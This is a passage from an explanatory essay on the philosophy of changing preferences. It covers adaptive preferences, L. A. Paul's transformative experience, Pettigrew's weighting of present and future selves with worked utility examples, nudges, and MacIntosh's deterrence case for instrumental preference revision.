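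Wei Dai asks why people's preferences divide into beliefs and values at all, and suggests that one reason may be convenience, since an agent that divides them has to update only its beliefs when it learns something. Dai connects the question to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under this proposal, an AI would work out what an ideal humanity would want, partly by replacing people's false beliefs with true ones while treating their values with much more respect. If the same preferences can be divided in more than one way, it is unclear what the AI should correct and what it should leave alone. The medical student's case is a further problem for the proposal, because correcting the student's beliefs also changes the student's values.

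### Judging preferences by their content

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. Nussbaum argues that they were badly off before they complained, because they lacked things everyone should be able to have, such as health and control over their surroundings. She does not try to reconstruct what people would want with better information. She also thinks it can be harmless or even good for people to adapt their desires to their circumstances. For example, children who want to fly like birds are probably better off when they stop wanting to.

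On this view, how a preference arose matters less than what it leads a person to accept. We don't have to separate the women's beliefs from their tastes to say that they need clean water. But someone has to decide which things everyone should be able to have, and a person who sincerely does not want one of them may resent the decision.

The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), tries to reduce this danger. Khader considers a preference suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if it developed in conditions that made flourishing difficult, and if we would expect the person to give it up in better conditions. Khader wants outsiders to treat this judgement as a starting point for discussion with the people concerned. Suppose a woman eats last because she depends on her husband's goodwill. She may want more food as much as anyone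 does, but have correctly judged that demanding it would do her more harm than good. If so, her preference for eating last is derived, and an independent income would help her more than an attempt to change her values.

Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test is whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection, even if they never reflect on it. Someone who took up walking because they could not afford to sail would probably endorse that preference.

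Bruckner's test is less paternalistic than Nussbaum's list, but its results depend on which values people use when they reflect. The village women might have endorsed their lack of concern if they had judged it by standards that had also adapted. If they must instead judge it by the standards they would have after trying a better life, the test faces the same problem as the labourer's informed preferences. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* looks for a mistake in the reasoning, and argues that some people change the meaning of the reasons that support their new preference. For example, someone who always took "a good job" to mean an interesting one might, after failing to get one, start using the phrase to mean a job close to home. This could explain what is wrong with some adaptive preferences, but not with those of people who have simply stopped minding.

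Nussbaum and Khader have the stronger position in cases of severe deprivation, because malnutrition harms people whether or not they resent it. Bruckner's view is more convincing where several ways of life are good enough and people have come to like the one open to them.

### Choices that change the chooser

Becoming a parent can change people's preferences as much as deprivation can, but people often choose to do it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and also changes their core preferences. Having a first child may do both, while tasting a durian for the first time teaches someone what durians taste like but probably doesn't change their core preferences.

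Paul thinks that people normally make big decisions by imagining each possible future and asking how much they would value living it. Someone who has never been a parent cannot accurately judge how much they would value being one, so they cannot supply one of the utilities needed to calculate expected utility. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) points out that this is a problem for people who want to use decision theory to work out what to do or to justify their choice, but not a counterexample to the theory's consistency axioms.

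Paul's own solution is to decide based on how much one wants to discover what the new life is like. But people considering parenthood usually care about much more than curiosity.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests treating one's future utility as another thing to be uncertain about. Suppose 60% of parents who resemble the chooser value their lives at 9 and 40% at 4. The chooser could then give parenthood an expected utility of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7. Paul objects that averages from other people are not detailed enough to tell someone how they would find parenthood, and that relying on these averages would make the choice less authentic. The first objection justifies more uncertainty, but the chooser can still do the calculation. The second will not trouble people who are happy to learn from others' experience.

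Someone who knew all the utilities would still have to choose between two sets of preferences. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) describes a person who spends most of their free time with close friends and helping at an evening club for disabled adults. They prefer this life to being a parent, but know that they would come to prefer being a parent if they adopted a child.

One response, similar to Stigler and Becker's, is to look for a deeper preference that stays the same. Someone who loves rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety, for example, might want physical pleasure at both ages. Pettigrew finds it hard to say what the corresponding preference would be in the adoption case. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed asking which preferences one would prefer to have. But Pettigrew points out that the answer may change too, since a parent would probably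 prefer to have a parent's preferences.

### Weighing present and future selves

*Choosing for changing selves I* describes a person as a group of selves who exist at different times and have different values. Pettigrew proposes that the self making the decision should use a weighted average of all the selves' utilities. He came to this view after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child.

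Leaving past selves aside, suppose option A has a utility of 3 for the present self and 9 for the future self it would produce, while option B has a utility of 6 for the present self and 7 for the future self it would produce.

| Weight on the present self | A | B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | B |
| 1/2 | 6 | 6.5 | B |
| 1/4 | 7.5 | 6.75 | A |
| 0 | 9 | 7 | A |

If the present self has weight w, A is worth 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w and B is worth 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w. So A is better when w is below 0.4.

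The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs would set w at 1, counting only present utilities, because in decision theory people should maximise expected utility by their current beliefs and utilities. This fits instrumental rationality, since aims that a person does not yet have are not theirs to pursue. It need not ignore future satisfaction, because people who care about that can include it in their present utilities. If they do, Pettigrew's average risks counting that satisfaction twice, once as something the present self cares about and once as the future self's own utility.

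But some people care very little about their future selves, or dislike what they will become. A young radical who expects to turn conservative might give away their savings to stop their older self from enjoying them. Isaacs's rule allows this, and anyone who finds it unreasonable has to give some weight to the older self's preferences.

### What could fix the weights?

The two selves' figures can be compared only if both use the same scale, as with the ambitious lawyer's two outlooks. If we halved every utility of the self that A produces, A's 9 would become 4.5. With a weight of 1/4 on the present, A would then be worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 4.5 = 4.125, and B would be better. Halving the scale has the same effect as halving the future self's weight. So someone who saw a person choose A could not tell whether the person gave the future a large weight or expected to care very strongly about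 the new life, because the choice depends on the product of weight and utility, just as Mr Smith's depended on the product of probability and utility.

Even with a common scale, no fixed weight leads to sensible choices in every case. Suppose a pill would make someone devote their life to counting blades of grass, and that life has a utility of 1 to the present self and 20 to the future self. Taking the pill then has a weighted utility of 20 − 19w. A person should choose A over B only if w is below 0.4, but B over the pill only if w is above 13/18, or about 0.72. Someone who thinks that adopting a child can be reasonable, but that taking the pill cannot, therefore needs different weights for different future selves.

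Pettigrew gives more weight to selves that are more closely connected to the present one, for example by shared memories, beliefs and values. In the example, someone might give a weight of 3/4 to the selves that A and B produce but only 1/10 to the grass counter. The pill is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, well below both A and B. A person may also owe some weight to a past self's goal if they benefit from sacrifices that self made towards it.

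However, weighting selves by shared values also counts against A if A changes a person's values more than B does. If the self that A produces had a weight of only 0.4, A would be worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.4, less than B. This method gives the least weight to the future selves that disagree most with the present one, even though they most need someone to represent their interests. Another option is to give the grass counter little weight because counting grass is not a worthwhile way to live. That would solve the problem, but it requires judging the content of preferences, as Nussbaum's approach does.

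Pettigrew thinks that rationality places few strict limits on the weights, so two reasonable people could agree on all the utilities in the example and still make different choices. This seems right for decisions such as whether to adopt, though it means that the calculation clarifies a disagreement without settling it.

The weights also matter when governments try to influence people's choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", suggested that a nudge is acceptable if people approve of it by their own standards. Pettigrew describes a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push someone into adopting. The new parent loves the child and, on learning what happened, is glad the government did it. The nudge passes the test only because it changed the standards by which the parent judges it. The industrial workers' preference for industrial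 life is weak evidence for the same reason. Pettigrew has since used the weighted average to look for a better test that would take account of what the person valued beforehand. But a weighted average alone would not rule out emotional blackmail if the future self cared enough about the result.

### Changing preferences because it pays

In the cases so far, preferences changed as a side effect of deprivation or of a choice made for other reasons. In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, MacIntosh (1992) argues that it can be rational to adopt a new preference simply because having it would serve one's current preferences.

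His main example is nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country's leader wants only to minimise harm. An attack would cause 100 units of harm, and retaliating would cause another 100. If the enemy knows the leader would never retaliate, the chance of an attack is 0.5, so the expected harm is 50. If the enemy knows the leader would retaliate, the chance falls to 0.01, so the expected harm is 0.01 × 200 = 2. The leader therefore minimises expected harm by being someone who would retaliate. But once an attack has happened, retaliating only adds to the harm, so a leader who still wanted only to minimise harm would not do it, and an enemy who knew this would not be deterred.

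David Gauthier argued that the leader should intend to retaliate and then do so, even though retaliation no longer serves the leader's preferences. MacIntosh thinks that rational acts must always serve the preferences a person has when acting, so the leader should come to prefer retaliation for its own sake. This change is rational by the leader's old preferences, and once it has happened, retaliating after an attack is rational too, because it serves the new ones. MacIntosh adds that the new preference should apply only to attackers whom the threat could have deterred, since wanting to punish anyone else would do no good even before an attack.

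The leader's new preference is fundamental, even though the leader acquired it through a belief about how the enemy would respond. A belief can therefore give rise to a preference that no longer depends on it. The leader would keep the preference after losing the belief, whereas Pandora stops preferring an umbrella when she learns that it will stay dry.

Gregory Kavka, who wrote about the paradoxes of deterrence, objected that preferences should rest on features of the things preferred. If the only reason for each preference is that it serves an earlier one, it is hard to see why satisfying any of them should matter. MacIntosh replies that people are born with some basic preferences, which they care about satisfying without needing a reason, and that these preferences can justify new ones.

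He also compares preferences with beliefs. It would be irrational to believe something because someone offered money for it, since beliefs should follow the evidence, but MacIntosh thinks that basic preferences have no corresponding standard to violate. This relies on beliefs and preferences being different kinds of state. If wanting to retaliate were a way of believing that retaliation is good, the leader would be adopting a belief because it was useful. MacIntosh suggests that the usefulness of the preference might make retaliation objectively better, but this is hard to accept when everyone it could have protected is already dead.

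Pettigrew's average would undermine the plan if the leader used it after an attack. Suppose retaliating has a utility of −100 for the leader's earlier self and 60 for the new one. With equal weights, its average utility is −20, so the leader would not retaliate, and an enemy who foresaw this would attack. MacIntosh avoids the problem by counting only the preferences the leader has when acting. Under the same rule, the person choosing between A and B would choose B, because their present self values B at 6 and A at 3. But if they ended up with A anyway and came to prefer it, the rule would give them no reason to switch to B.
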